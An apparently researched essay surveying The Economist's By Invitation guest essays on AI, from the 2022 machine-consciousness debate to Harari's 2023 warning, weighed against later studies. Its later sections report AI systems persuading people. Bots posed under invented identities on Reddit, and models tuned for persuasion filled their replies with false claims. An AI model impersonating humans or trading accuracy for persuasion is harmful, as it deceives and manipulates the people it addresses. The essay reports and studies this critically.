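# By Invitation: The Economist's guest essays on artificial intelligence

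## What is By Invitation, and how does it differ from The Economist's own voice on AI?

By Invitation is the section of The Economist, a London weekly founded in 1843, that publishes signed essays by people who do not work there. Presidents, prime ministers, Nobel laureates and scientists have written for it. Since 2022 the section has included essays on artificial intelligence (AI). A few of them are now often cited in debates about the technology, above all one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari from April 2023.

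The byline on a By Invitation essay matters more than it would in most newspapers, because The Economist publishes almost everything else without one. An argument about AI in its pages is usually the view of either a named outsider or the newspaper itself, so it is a mistake to cite Harari's essay as The Economist's opinion.

### Why the newspaper has no bylines

A guide for readers on The Economist's website in 2021 explained why its articles are anonymous. James Wilson, the founder, wrote the first few issues almost alone, but the lack of bylines and his use of "we" made it seem that he had a staff. Anonymity now lets many people write in one voice. Any member of the editorial staff may join the weekly debates over the leaders, the unsigned editorials that state the newspaper's own view. Journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily. But the main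 reason the guide gives is the belief that what is written matters more than who wrote it.

That conviction does not apply to a guest essay. When a former director of an AI company writes about how such companies behave, her first-hand experience is a good part of the evidence. Because guest essays are signed, the editors can also print views they do not hold. Two guests can contradict each other in the same week, which would be embarrassing if it happened in two leaders.

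Readers have to weigh a guest's interests for themselves. Staff journalists must disclose shareholdings, directorships and freelance work, and the editor-in-chief keeps a register, but The Economist's guide has no matching rule for outside authors. In 2021 the company's own board included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The guide commits the newspaper to editorial independence, and there is no sign that a director ever had a say in choosing the essays.

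### From a web panel to a page in print

The name By Invitation is older than the section in its present form. In June 2010 The Economist launched a website feature with that name. The first instalment was "Economics by Invitation", in which 55 economists were to answer questions from the editors, according to MediaPost's *'Economist' Launches New Interactive Web Feature* (2010). A second trade report, *Economist begins to roll out new online commentary feature* (2010), said that the feature was outside the paywall and funded by advertising, and that registered readers could comment below. The company planned more topics for later that year.

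By December 2020 the format had changed. An archived copy of the section's web page, *By Invitation*, has twelve separate essays, each with its own headline, grouped under themes such as "Responding to covid-19". The grouping still partly resembled the panel, as five of the twelve essays dealt with the integrity of the American election. A regular place in print seems to have come later. The 2021 guide from The Economist mentions only special reports and retiring editors' farewells as signed work in the weekly issue, so either guests had no fixed page yet or the guide's writer did not count them. In the issue of July 25th 2026, guests have a fixed page between the letters and the briefing.

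The 2010 panel and the guest-essay section share a name and a basic idea: editors ask outsiders to contribute under their own names. It is plausible but undocumented that the panel continued without a break into the section, so it is safer to call the panel a predecessor than the first instalment.

### What the editors control

The editor of By Invitation described the job in a newsletter from The Economist (2026). That year's guests had included Argentina's president, Spain's prime minister, two Nobel laureates and a founder of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Guests get questions about their copy, and one of these contributors, whom the editor would not name, called one such question "moronic". Guest essays are rarely anonymous, whereas anonymity is the rule in the rest of the newspaper. The most popular guest essay of 2026 up to then was an exception, written by an unnamed former senior official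 in the Russian government. It was the first anonymous piece since the editor took over "more than three years ago".

That remark about dates puts the handover in 2023 at the latest. The editor gives no name, and who edited the AI essays of 2022 and early 2023 is unconfirmed. A conference biography, Impact CEE's *Kenneth Cukier*, says that Cukier, a senior editor at the newspaper, was once its commentary editor, but it gives no dates and does not mention the section. It would be a mistake to attribute all the essays to one person's plan.

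The Economist does not appear to have published a policy on guest essays about AI, so how the editors frame them has to be inferred from choices that readers can see, such as whom they invite and when. In 2022 they ran two essays on machine consciousness that reached opposite conclusions. In April 2023 they ran a call for an international AI agency and Harari's warning, as well as a leader on AI.

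The editors' least obvious tool is pairing guest essays with the paper's own journalism. On the cover of The Economist for July 25th 2026, they asked whether readers should be afraid of Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind SpaceX and one of the few men who set the pace in AI. The issue contained a leader on him, a long interview with him and a guest essay on "Muskian capitalism" by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Two weeks earlier the editors had built the same package around the Russian oligarch Andrey Melnichenko, except that he wrote the guest essay himself. Someone who reads O'Reilly's essay on its own online misses the argument the editors arranged around it.

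The editors also choose which replies to print. The first letter in that July issue responds to the Melnichenko package. Its writer notes, perhaps as a complaint, that the newspaper had given Melnichenko a cover leader, an interview and an essay. The writer groups the newspaper's own leader with its guest's essay, a confusion that the signature on the essay ought to prevent.

### Headlines and standfirsts

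The editors introduce each guest essay with a headline and a standfirst, the line beneath the headline that sums up the piece. In 2020 headlines usually consisted of a name, the word "on" and a subject. "Katy Milkman on how to nudge people to accept a covid-19 vaccine", from the archived *By Invitation* page, implies no opinion. But "Jack Goldsmith on why Donald Trump's obstructionism will fail" does, because "why" presupposes the failure.

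The standfirsts of that period were bolder. The editors wrote flatly, under Milkman's name, that a catastrophe would unfold if people rejected immunisation. Only one of the twelve standfirsts ends by attributing the opinion to the guest. It introduces an essay by Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, who held that only democracy could keep his country together. The editors added "says the prime minister", perhaps because he had such a direct stake in the subject.

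With the AI essays, the claim and its attribution moved into the headline. "Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation" puts the author first, and "argues" suggests that other people disagree. The attribution can also come last, as in "Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness, according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas", where the claim reads like fact until readers learn that it comes from a researcher at Google. The editors also used "according to" for the opposite claim by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, so the two headlines together didn't indicate the newspaper's own opinion.

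"The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence, say two AI experts" identifies Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel by a credential instead of by name. "Say" is neutral, but "experts" is not quite, because the editors are vouching for their expertise.

None of this amounts to endorsement, but a headline makes that clear only while it attributes the view to a guest. Without its last four words, which do this, the Marcus and Reuel headline has the same grammar as *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a July 2026 piece in The Economist's own voice. Even the editors sometimes leave out the guest's name. In the notes on the July 25th cover, The Economist billed O'Reilly's essay as "Muskian capitalism: By Invitation, page 16", and only a reader who knew what By Invitation meant could tell that an outsider had written it.

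### The newspaper's own line on AI

The Economist describes its politics as classical liberalism. According to its guide, government should take power and wealth from individuals only with "an excellent reason". In its editorials on AI, the paper can be read as slowly working out whether AI provides such a reason.

In a 2015 leader, The Economist took up the fears of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates about AI and argued that the question was how to worry wisely. It considered surveillance and lost jobs nearer dangers than machines with general intelligence and interests of their own, which it thought were a very long way off and might never be possible. It found reassurance about the distant danger in the way people already use oversight and rules to control armies, markets and bureaucracies, which have superhuman capacities and can do great harm. It argued that AI systems should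 likewise be open to scrutiny and have an off-switch, and that these constraints need not hold back progress.

The phrase came back in April 2023 as a headline, "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence". The leader opened with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that called for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. Musk had signed it. A library copy preserves the leader and its companion article as The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023). *Technology and society. How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (Carmona, 2023) summarised the leader as questions and answers about the risks and opportunities of large language models.

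A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it produce language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Developers then give the model a second round of training, called post-training, in which they show it examples of useful answers, and human testers then instruct it further in what it should and should not do. Most of the AI essays in By Invitation since 2022 are about these models or what might develop from them.

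By July 2025 the tone was darker. In a long unsigned briefing, *Artificially incautious*, The Economist described laboratories that feared their own product but sped up anyway, each convinced that a rival would press on if it paused. Its best evidence is a forecasting exercise in which biologists and professional forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists. The median answers were 2030 and 2034, but when the researchers tested an existing OpenAI model, it already did. The briefing is careful in ways a leader need not be. It attributes the estimate of a 10-20% chance of human extinction to Geoffrey Hinton, includes the view of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, that such fears were absurd, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had criticised one of the more lurid safety experiments for overwrought inferences.

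Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief, was more personal in her letter introducing that issue. She wrote that she was "both excited and alarmed", and struck by how nervous many AI pioneers were in private. She also pointed readers to a second briefing, on the possibility of explosive economic growth, and said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should provoke wonder despite the risks.

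The clearest break came in April 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted it to about 50 big firms. The Economist's leader *America wakes up to AI’s dangerous power* (2026) called that restriction wise and said a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". It sketched a scheme in which vetted users would get the strongest models early, industry-led bodies would test those models for different uses, and the government could require certification from those bodies before a general release.

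The leader gives nearly as much space to objections to this scheme as to its merits. Limited release, it argues, would entrench the biggest companies, split the economy between firms with access and firms without, and invite lobbying. It also might not work, because open models, which anyone can download and adapt, were only months behind and their makers might ignore the rules.

By early July the American government had imposed and then lifted export controls on a milder version of Mythos, and The Economist called the government's efforts so far a mess. The newspaper now wanted a formal evaluation period and a staggered release. It argued that elected politicians should decide how much risk to tolerate, then leave the testing to industry bodies under government oversight, as in finance and electric power. It considered a permanent block on powerful models unworkable and undesirable, since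 societies adapt better to gradual improvement than to sudden change.

The Economist's view of timing has changed almost completely. In 2015 it considered AI that thinks better than people very distant, but in its July 2026 leader on Musk it wrote that this would happen "soon". Its view of remedies has changed less than the headlines suggest. It dismissed Musk's plan for a few AI pioneers to vet each other's models as flimsy and self-serving, largely because the plan gave institutions so little role, which is the argument it made in 2015 about armies and markets. The main change on remedies is that The Economist thought in 2015 that constraints and progress could go together, whereas in its Mythos leader it called the trade-offs "acute".

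Some guests wanted stronger oversight than The Economist did. Marcus and Reuel asked for an international agency in 2023. Three years later, The Economist wrote in its leader on Mythos that AI safety would "eventually" demand international co-operation. Two former OpenAI directors wrote in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves, a stricter position than that of the newspaper, which prefers industry bodies overseen by government. The 2026 leaders deal with what AI can do and who controls it, and do not discuss consciousness, as guest essays did in 2022.

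### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

The heads of AI laboratories also speak with the newspaper's editors outside By Invitation. In January 2026 Minton Beddoes chaired a conversation at Davos between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a sequel to one she had moderated in Paris the year before. They discussed artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei guessed that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Hassabis kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

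Guest essayists are not interrupted mid-argument, as Amodei and Hassabis were when Minton Beddoes questioned them. Amodei said that he would prefer Hassabis's slower timetable, and she replied, "Well, you could just slow down." He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get, so America should stop selling them chips. Hassabis thought a somewhat slower pace might be good and wanted international minimum safety standards. Minton Beddoes told both men that AI had so far had no discernible effect on the labour market, and asked whether a popular backlash might push governments into foolish measures. Three months later, the Economist leader on Mythos raised the same worry, warning that public anger could lead to overregulation.

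There is no confirmed By Invitation essay by Amodei or Hassabis. Hassabis's July 2026 plan for a body to test the most advanced models appeared in an article in the Business section, which also ran Musk's interview. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) discusses the plan. Agüera y Arcas was working at Google when he wrote his By Invitation essay, so the editors do not reserve the guest page for critics of the laboratories.

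## What have guest scientists and scholars said AI is?

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, a Google researcher and a cognitive scientist wrote opposing By Invitation essays on whether artificial neural networks were becoming conscious. These networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, underlie language models. Each man based much of his argument on a short conversation with one model.

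### LaMDA and the dandelion

In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) described a playground scene to LaMDA, Google's dialogue model. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion while glancing at Ramesh. Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. Agüera y Arcas asked what Lucy might be thinking, and LaMDA replied that she might feel slighted or might think Mateo a bully. When asked why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier, LaMDA replied that Lucy was learning that Mateo "may not always be a good playmate".

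The second answer impressed him most. In his view, LaMDA had to keep track of what Ramesh felt about what Lucy had learned about what Mateo thought of her gift. He calls this high-order social modelling.

He gets from there to consciousness in several steps. LaMDA learned its 137bn parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by predicting missing words in text from the web. He argues that memory alone can't explain its success at this task, because no amount of training text could cover every possible sentence. He also doesn't think it matters much that the model receives only words, since a brain receives only patterns of neural activity and has to predict some of them from others. Much of the text is people talking to each other, and predicting what people will say takes some model of what they think.

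Agüera y Arcas draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, according to which human intelligence grew out of competition to understand other people. People who can model others can use the same ability to model themselves. In the view he favours, consciousness is just the word for what it is like to model ourselves and others.

Agüera y Arcas never wrote in the essay that LaMDA was conscious, and the conversation would not have supported that claim. At most it is evidence that LaMDA could model other people. His account puts a model of oneself at the core of consciousness, and the conversation contains nothing about LaMDA itself. Even the evidence of social modelling is thin. He told LaMDA in his question that Ramesh had wanted to play with Lucy, so LaMDA only had to connect a snub with someone else's satisfaction, a connection common in fiction. He also admits that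 the model made occasional "absurd blunders", but one conversation doesn't show how often.

Agüera y Arcas (2025) filled the gap three years later in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, arguing that modern AI models are conscious on his account. A model that acts as a helpful assistant has to model a "self" that fits the role, the user, and the user's idea of the assistant. He uses an analogy to answer the objection that a machine might do all this and feel nothing. If an animal picks only the fruit in a forest, nobody suspects it of being a "fruit zombie" that selects fruit without recognising it, because recognising fruit just is being able to select it. Likewise, he says, consciousness just is the ability to model other minds and their models of one's own.

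The analogy assumes what he needs to prove. Most people would accept that definition of recognition, but his opponents dispute whether experience can be defined by what a system does. He concedes that perhaps no answer will satisfy everyone.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, had no objection in principle to a conscious machine, because he had long maintained that creativity, humour and consciousness emerge from trillions of tiny computations in the brain. His doubts about whether the neural networks of the time were conscious came from talking to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model.

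Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that made no sense. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, its answer was 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, its answer was October 2016. Another answer was that a violin would break into four parts if someone dropped a jelly bean on it.

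Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that its prose drew on no concepts, only on a huge amount of absorbed text. He thought people missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in that text.

He thought a future system with vision, hearing and a body might form flexible concepts and spot absurd questions, but that even then it would not be conscious unless it knew itself, including its habits, strengths and weaknesses, as well as people know themselves. He calls this kind of self-knowledge a "strange loop" and guessed that it was at least decades away.

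His best-known evidence has little to do with his own criterion. The nonsense questions test whether a system notices that a question about bridges or violins is absurd, and he says himself that a system could pass and still not be conscious. The criterion is also very strict. Mice and babies don't know their own strengths and weaknesses as well as an adult does, yet few people would deny that they have experiences. Both essayists put a model of the self at the centre of consciousness, and they disagree mainly about how good that model has to be and whether language models are developing one.

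### Sejnowski's retest and the Lemoine affair

In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) put some of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 again. His first prompt described the model as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, and it produced the same sort of rubbish. After he added one sentence telling it to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, GPT-3 gave the correct host city for the 1992 Olympics and labelled the questions about the Channel walk and the Egyptian bridge as nonsense. When also told to explain itself, it rejected a question about how many angels fit on a pin, saying that angels are not physical and take up no space.

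That is hard to reconcile with Hofstadter's claim that there was nothing behind GPT-3's prose but absorbed text. A system that can sort absurd questions from sensible ones must contain some information about the difference. But Sejnowski tried only a few questions, and he had warned the model that some might be nonsense. Hofstadter had complained that GPT-3 did not notice nonsense by itself, and without the warning it still didn't. In Sejnowski's unwarned run, GPT-3 gave the record for walking across the Channel as 10 hours and 33 minutes and dated the bridge's second trip to 1978, so it was inventing its answers afresh each time, much as Hofstadter had said. Sejnowski replies that a person who answered like this might just be playing along with the joke.

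Newer chatbots usually reject questions as crude as Hofstadter's without being warned, so his examples are not good evidence about current systems. He had asked readers not to hold him to his guess of decades. Within about a year, he said in interviews that newer models had shaken some of his core beliefs and that their progress frightened him.

Sejnowski also explains a third conversation, in which Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, interviewed LaMDA. Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient and deserved to be treated as a person. Google suspended him and later fired him. Lemoine had begun the interview by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asking whether that was true. Sejnowski writes that nobody should be surprised that LaMDA answered yes after such an opening.

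He suggests that in all three conversations the model mirrored the interviewer, giving each man roughly what his questions invited. He calls this a reverse Turing test, because it may reveal more about the person asking than about the machine. To check the idea, he proposes that human raters score the intelligence of interviewers and of the models' replies. The two scores should rise and fall together. Hofstadter fits this version of the idea poorly, since he is a very clever interviewer who got very stupid answers. Models seem more likely to match the kind of conversation they are given, whether earnest or absurd, than the interviewer's intelligence.

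In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in November 2022, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what would count as evidence of consciousness in such a model. Google had said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it", which made him curious about the evidence on either side. He gave little weight to Lemoine's main evidence, the model's own reports. Reed Berkowitz later put a slightly altered version of Lemoine's question to GPT-3 and got denials of sentience. LaMDA had also learned from a mass of human writing about consciousness, so its ability to imitate such writing is weak evidence that it is conscious.

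Chalmers distinguishes consciousness from self-consciousness, which both By Invitation essays conflate. By consciousness he means subjective experience, and self-consciousness is only one form of it. A cat can have experiences without much of a model of itself. He also gives some support to the step Agüera y Arcas needed most. Natural selection rewards only reproductive success, yet it produced eyes and wings. Similarly, training that rewards only correct prediction might produce real models of the world inside a network. Researchers have to investigate whether it does. Chalmers finds no strong evidence that the models of 2022 were conscious, but thinks their general abilities give the idea some limited support.

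### Markets, bureaucracies and shoggoths

A year later, in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) approached the question through social science. They begin with an internet meme that shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H.P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, behind a friendly mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants that rebelled against their makers, and the meme spread among people who fear that AI will displace or destroy humanity. Farrell and Shalizi reply that markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy are shoggoths too, and that we have lived among them for centuries.

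The comparison depends on how these systems condense knowledge. In a longer version of the argument, *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A car-battery maker needs to know only what lithium costs, not how it is mined, because the price sums up what many other people know. Officials do something similar when they fit complicated lives into categories, as do pollsters when they turn half-formed opinions into percentages. A language model condenses an enormous body of writing. All these summaries lose detail, and no single mind could grasp everything behind them. Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, says such a model is more like a library catalogue than an individual mind.

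Farrell asks what will happen when officials use language models to decide cases. People can, in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and work out why someone made it. Tracing a decision back through a model's training text and billions of numbers is far harder, which is a problem for anyone who wants to appeal.

The essay's weakest step is from the likeness between AI and markets or bureaucracies to the conclusion that fears of an AI revolt are fantasy. A commenter on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post about the essay on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that markets and bureaucracies would cease to exist if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would carry on. Another commenter answered that the essay exists to reject that picture of AI. But Shalizi himself notes a difference that supports the objection, which is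 that markets and states "actually run on human beings", while language models only take in what human beings have produced. People can stop a market by refusing to trade, but a model doesn't need their participation in the same way.

Farrell and Shalizi still hold this view. They set out the scholarly version with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), they call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Companies now sell models as agents that carry out long tasks alone, which makes the catalogue comparison less natural than it was in 2023 but doesn't refute it, because an agent can work all day on an assignment without having motives of its own. But a system without motives could still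 do a lot of damage, so even if they are right about the category, that would not show that the fears are baseless.

### AI risk as a religious quarrel

Farrell returned in December 2023 with an essay about the people who argue over AI. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, his republished version, describes a schism between two sects. One dreads a godlike AI and grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whose "rationalist" movement tried to improve human reasoning and stop AI from destroying humankind. The other worships progress, and its creed is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in which Farrell counts the words "we believe" 113 times. He traces both sects to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted that superhuman machines would soon end ordinary human history.

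The essay is funny and often unfair. Farrell correctly reports that Yudkowsky wrote a 660,000-word Harry Potter story, which has no bearing on whether he is right about AI. An idea can begin in science fiction and attract cranks and still be true. Farrell doesn't examine any of the reasons people give for thinking AI dangerous. One reader made much the same complaint under the republished version.

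His argument that the quarrel crowds out other subjects is stronger. At the British government's AI summit that November, he writes, existential risk and AI's promise took up the main event, and other questions went to a sideshow called the AI Fringe. Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology thinker, was organising a "Fringe of the Fringe" on topics such as communities, transparency and power. One conference is weak evidence about a whole debate, but the complaint doesn't depend on either sect being wrong.

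Farrell had named the futurist Ray Kurzweil among the optimists. Soon after, in his own essay, *How AI will transform the physical world*, Kurzweil (2024) predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. He also predicted that by 2035 at the latest, medicine would be good enough that ageing would no longer raise diligent people's yearly risk of death.

### Rituals that depend on effort

Farrell's third essay, written with the sociologist Marion Fourcade in September 2024, is narrower, which I think makes its argument stronger.

 

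Organisations rely on small ceremonies such as reference letters, annual reports and performance reviews. In *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, Farrell explains that he and Fourcade think language models suit these ceremonies well because they are good at finding the answer everyone expects, which is often what people want in a ceremony. A friend of his spent hours on a thoughtful diversity statement for an employer, then had ChatGPT produce one. The friend submitted their own version but suspected that the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's bland one.

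But some ceremonies work only because they take effort. An employee may accept a bad performance review from a manager who "has sweated over it", but not from one who left it to an algorithm. Farrell and Fourcade expect reference letters, peer reviews and even scientific papers to lose people's trust in the same way. They also assert that language models have no internal mental processes, which Agüera y Arcas would dispute. The argument about ceremonies doesn't depend on that claim, because a manager who left the review to a model would not have thought hard about the employee, even if the model had.

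Farrell quotes contrary evidence from Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school. In one experiment 82.4% of scientists found AI peer reviews more useful than at least some of the human reviews they had received. That is a low bar, as most scientists have had a useless review, and usefulness is different from legitimacy. A harder problem for Farrell and Fourcade is that their argument assumes people now believe that reviewers and managers take care. Using a machine destroys little trust where nobody believed this to begin with, as perhaps with the diversity statement.

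### Mollick on the IT department

Mollick (2026) begins his April guest essay, *The IT department*, by saying that nobody fully understands why a system built to predict the next word can also write good code, give strategic advice and respond with empathy. Yet most companies, he writes, treat it like any other business software, with performance targets and the IT department in charge.

Mollick thinks AI calls for wild experiments and a tolerance for failure, while the job of IT staff is to reduce risk, according to *Wharton's Mollick names the corporate department where AI goes to die*, the news site Hvylya's summary of the essay. He doesn't accuse IT staff of incompetence, but he argues that under their sole control AI will produce low-value busywork, or "workslop". A target such as having 90% of employees use AI every week gets compliance but changes little. In an interview that month,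 UNLEASH's *If you're not delegating work to AI, you’re not experimenting hard enough* (2026), he called "de-weirding" AI one of the worst mistakes a company can make.

Farrell and Shalizi want readers to see AI as a familiar monster, and Mollick's instinct is nearly the opposite. But AI's strangeness doesn't mean companies should be bold with it. If nobody fully understands why a system works, that is as good a reason to limit what it can access as to try it on many tasks. Mollick told UNLEASH that a user can now hand an AI seven or eight hours of work, and a company that does so will want to know which files the AI opened and what it changed.

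Microsoft's *AI at work* makes this objection in reply to Mollick. Its writer agrees that companies lag far behind what the models can do, but argues that permissions, access to company data and a record of what AI agents did allow firms to use AI widely. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such software, but the point is sound for any agent that works for hours unsupervised. Mollick could accept it, since his complaint is about IT having sole control. The IT department would keep the permissions and the records, and other departments would decide what to try.

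## What did Harari argue in April 2023, and does the argument hold?

Yuval Noah Harari, who teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* five months after ChatGPT came out. In the By Invitation essay, dated April 28th 2023, he argued that people had been watching for the wrong danger, because they had always feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means and had overlooked what a machine could do with words.

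### How words could be enough

Harari starts from the claim that culture is made of language. He says people created human rights and gods by telling stories and writing them down, since rights are not in our DNA and gods are not physical objects. More than 90% of money is only digital information, and it has value because of what bankers and finance ministers tell us about it. Because AI can now produce language, he concludes that it can influence the beliefs, laws and religions that hold societies together, even without robots or consciousness.

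The weak point in Harari's argument is the step from producing language to changing a culture. A law binds people because a parliament passed it and courts enforce it, and a constitution drafted by software changes nothing until somebody adopts it. Harari therefore needs to explain how AI's words would come to matter, and he spends most of the essay, which the Israeli news site Ynet reprinted as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, on such explanations.

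Harari first asks readers to imagine a 2024 presidential race in which AI tools mass-produce political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, already treated anonymous online messages as sacred texts, and the next such movement might revere texts that no human wrote.

Harari also argued that we may soon debate abortion or the war in Ukraine with bots that we take for people. Trying to persuade a bot is pointless, he wrote, but it can keep refining its messages until we change our minds.

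Harari thinks intimacy is even more powerful. He cites Blake Lemoine, an engineer who risked a good job for the chatbot LaMDA. Harari doubts that LaMDA was sentient, but the risk Lemoine took interests him more than that question. If AI can make people feel attached to it, whoever controls the AI can use that attachment to sell products or win votes.

He also expects people to rely on a single AI adviser, an "oracle" that replaces search engines, newspapers and advertisements. In the long run, he expects AI to take over the making of culture, since it can create its own ideas, while the printing press and radio only spread human ones. He thinks AI will imitate us at first, but that within a few decades people could be "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

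### Had anything been hacked?

Harari writes that "AI has thereby hacked the operating system of our civilisation", as if this had already happened, but nearly everything after that sentence is about what "might", "could" or "will" happen. By April 2023, AI had become good at language and one engineer had lost his job. Harari is describing a vulnerability that AI had not yet exploited.

In a debate filmed in London on September 11th 2023, Harari accepted a milder wording. He was debating Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and the video is on Harari's channel as *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023). The Economist's Zanny Minton Beddoes, who chaired the debate, asked Harari what he meant by saying that AI "risks" hacking the operating system. According to VoiceTube's transcript, he did not object to the word, and gave bots that impersonate people as one example.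 The claim is much easier to defend as a forecast of what AI might do.

His comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. He calls AI a new weapon of mass destruction that can "annihilate our mental and social world", and recalls that countries reshaped the international order after 1945 to contain nuclear technology. But those countries had seen what an atom bomb did to Hiroshima, and there is not yet a comparable example of a chatbot destroying a society. A released AI model is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because anyone can copy it, whereas governments can guard uranium and count warheads.

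Harari himself points out two more differences. He writes that nuclear weapons cannot invent more powerful ones, and in the debate he added that President Truman, not the bomb, decided to bomb Hiroshima. These differences make AI more frightening, as he intends, but they also make the nuclear precedent less useful, because a weapon that stays as its makers built it is far easier to inspect. The comparison supports the idea that frightened governments can act together, but it is little help in deciding what they should do.

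### The election that AI did not swing

The 2024 election was a fair test of Harari's first prediction, and the flood he described had little effect. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that someone could have made material similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, but its figure fits the other evidence.

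In the best-known American case, voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, which Biden still won.

A reader had predicted this in a comment on economist Pierre Lemieux's reply to Harari on Econlib, a libertarian-leaning economics site. Millions of people already produce political content for free, the reader pointed out, so "Attention is scarce, not text." Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued similarly in their paper *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people who want misinformation can already find plenty and most others see little of it, so a larger supply should change little.

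The first reader wanted to know how a bot would ever get him to listen. Another of Lemieux's readers, who had been playing along with a "wrong number" text scam, gave the best answer. In this kind of scam, the scammer chats for weeks to win the victim's trust before asking for money. A chatbot would make such patient, personal attention almost free.

For several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. Members learned of the experiment only when the moderators told them. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results, so the experiment is poor evidence about persuasion, but it shows that bots can join a political conversation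 unnoticed. It also shows a limit of the election studies, which could count only the AI content that somebody had spotted.

### What happens when people argue with a bot

Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested how persuasive AI is. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The experiments covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Conversation was roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. When the team combined the methods that worked best, the model shifted ratings by about 16 points on average.

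Harari had predicted that bots would succeed by tailoring their messages to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such tailoring added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to fill replies with facts and evidence made far more difference, but they also made the models less accurate. So Harari was right that arguing with a bot can change people's minds, but the bots in these experiments did it more by making many claims, some of them false, than by adapting to each person.

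In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI model could change voters' support for real candidates. In the months before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect earlier researchers measured for television-style political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by around ten points.

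These are large effects for politics, and the comparison is sound because both teams randomly assigned participants to each kind of conversation. But the participants had agreed to take part and mostly stayed to the end, whereas voters at home can close the window. If both parties use bots, much of the effect may also cancel out, which is roughly the "AI fights AI" contest that Harari imagined. Since his essay, it has become hard to argue that AI cannot persuade people, and the objection that remains is that it will struggle to get them to listen.

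### Friends and oracles

An AI companion doesn't have that problem, because its users come to it. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The technology site 404 Media reported the survey in November 2026, in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

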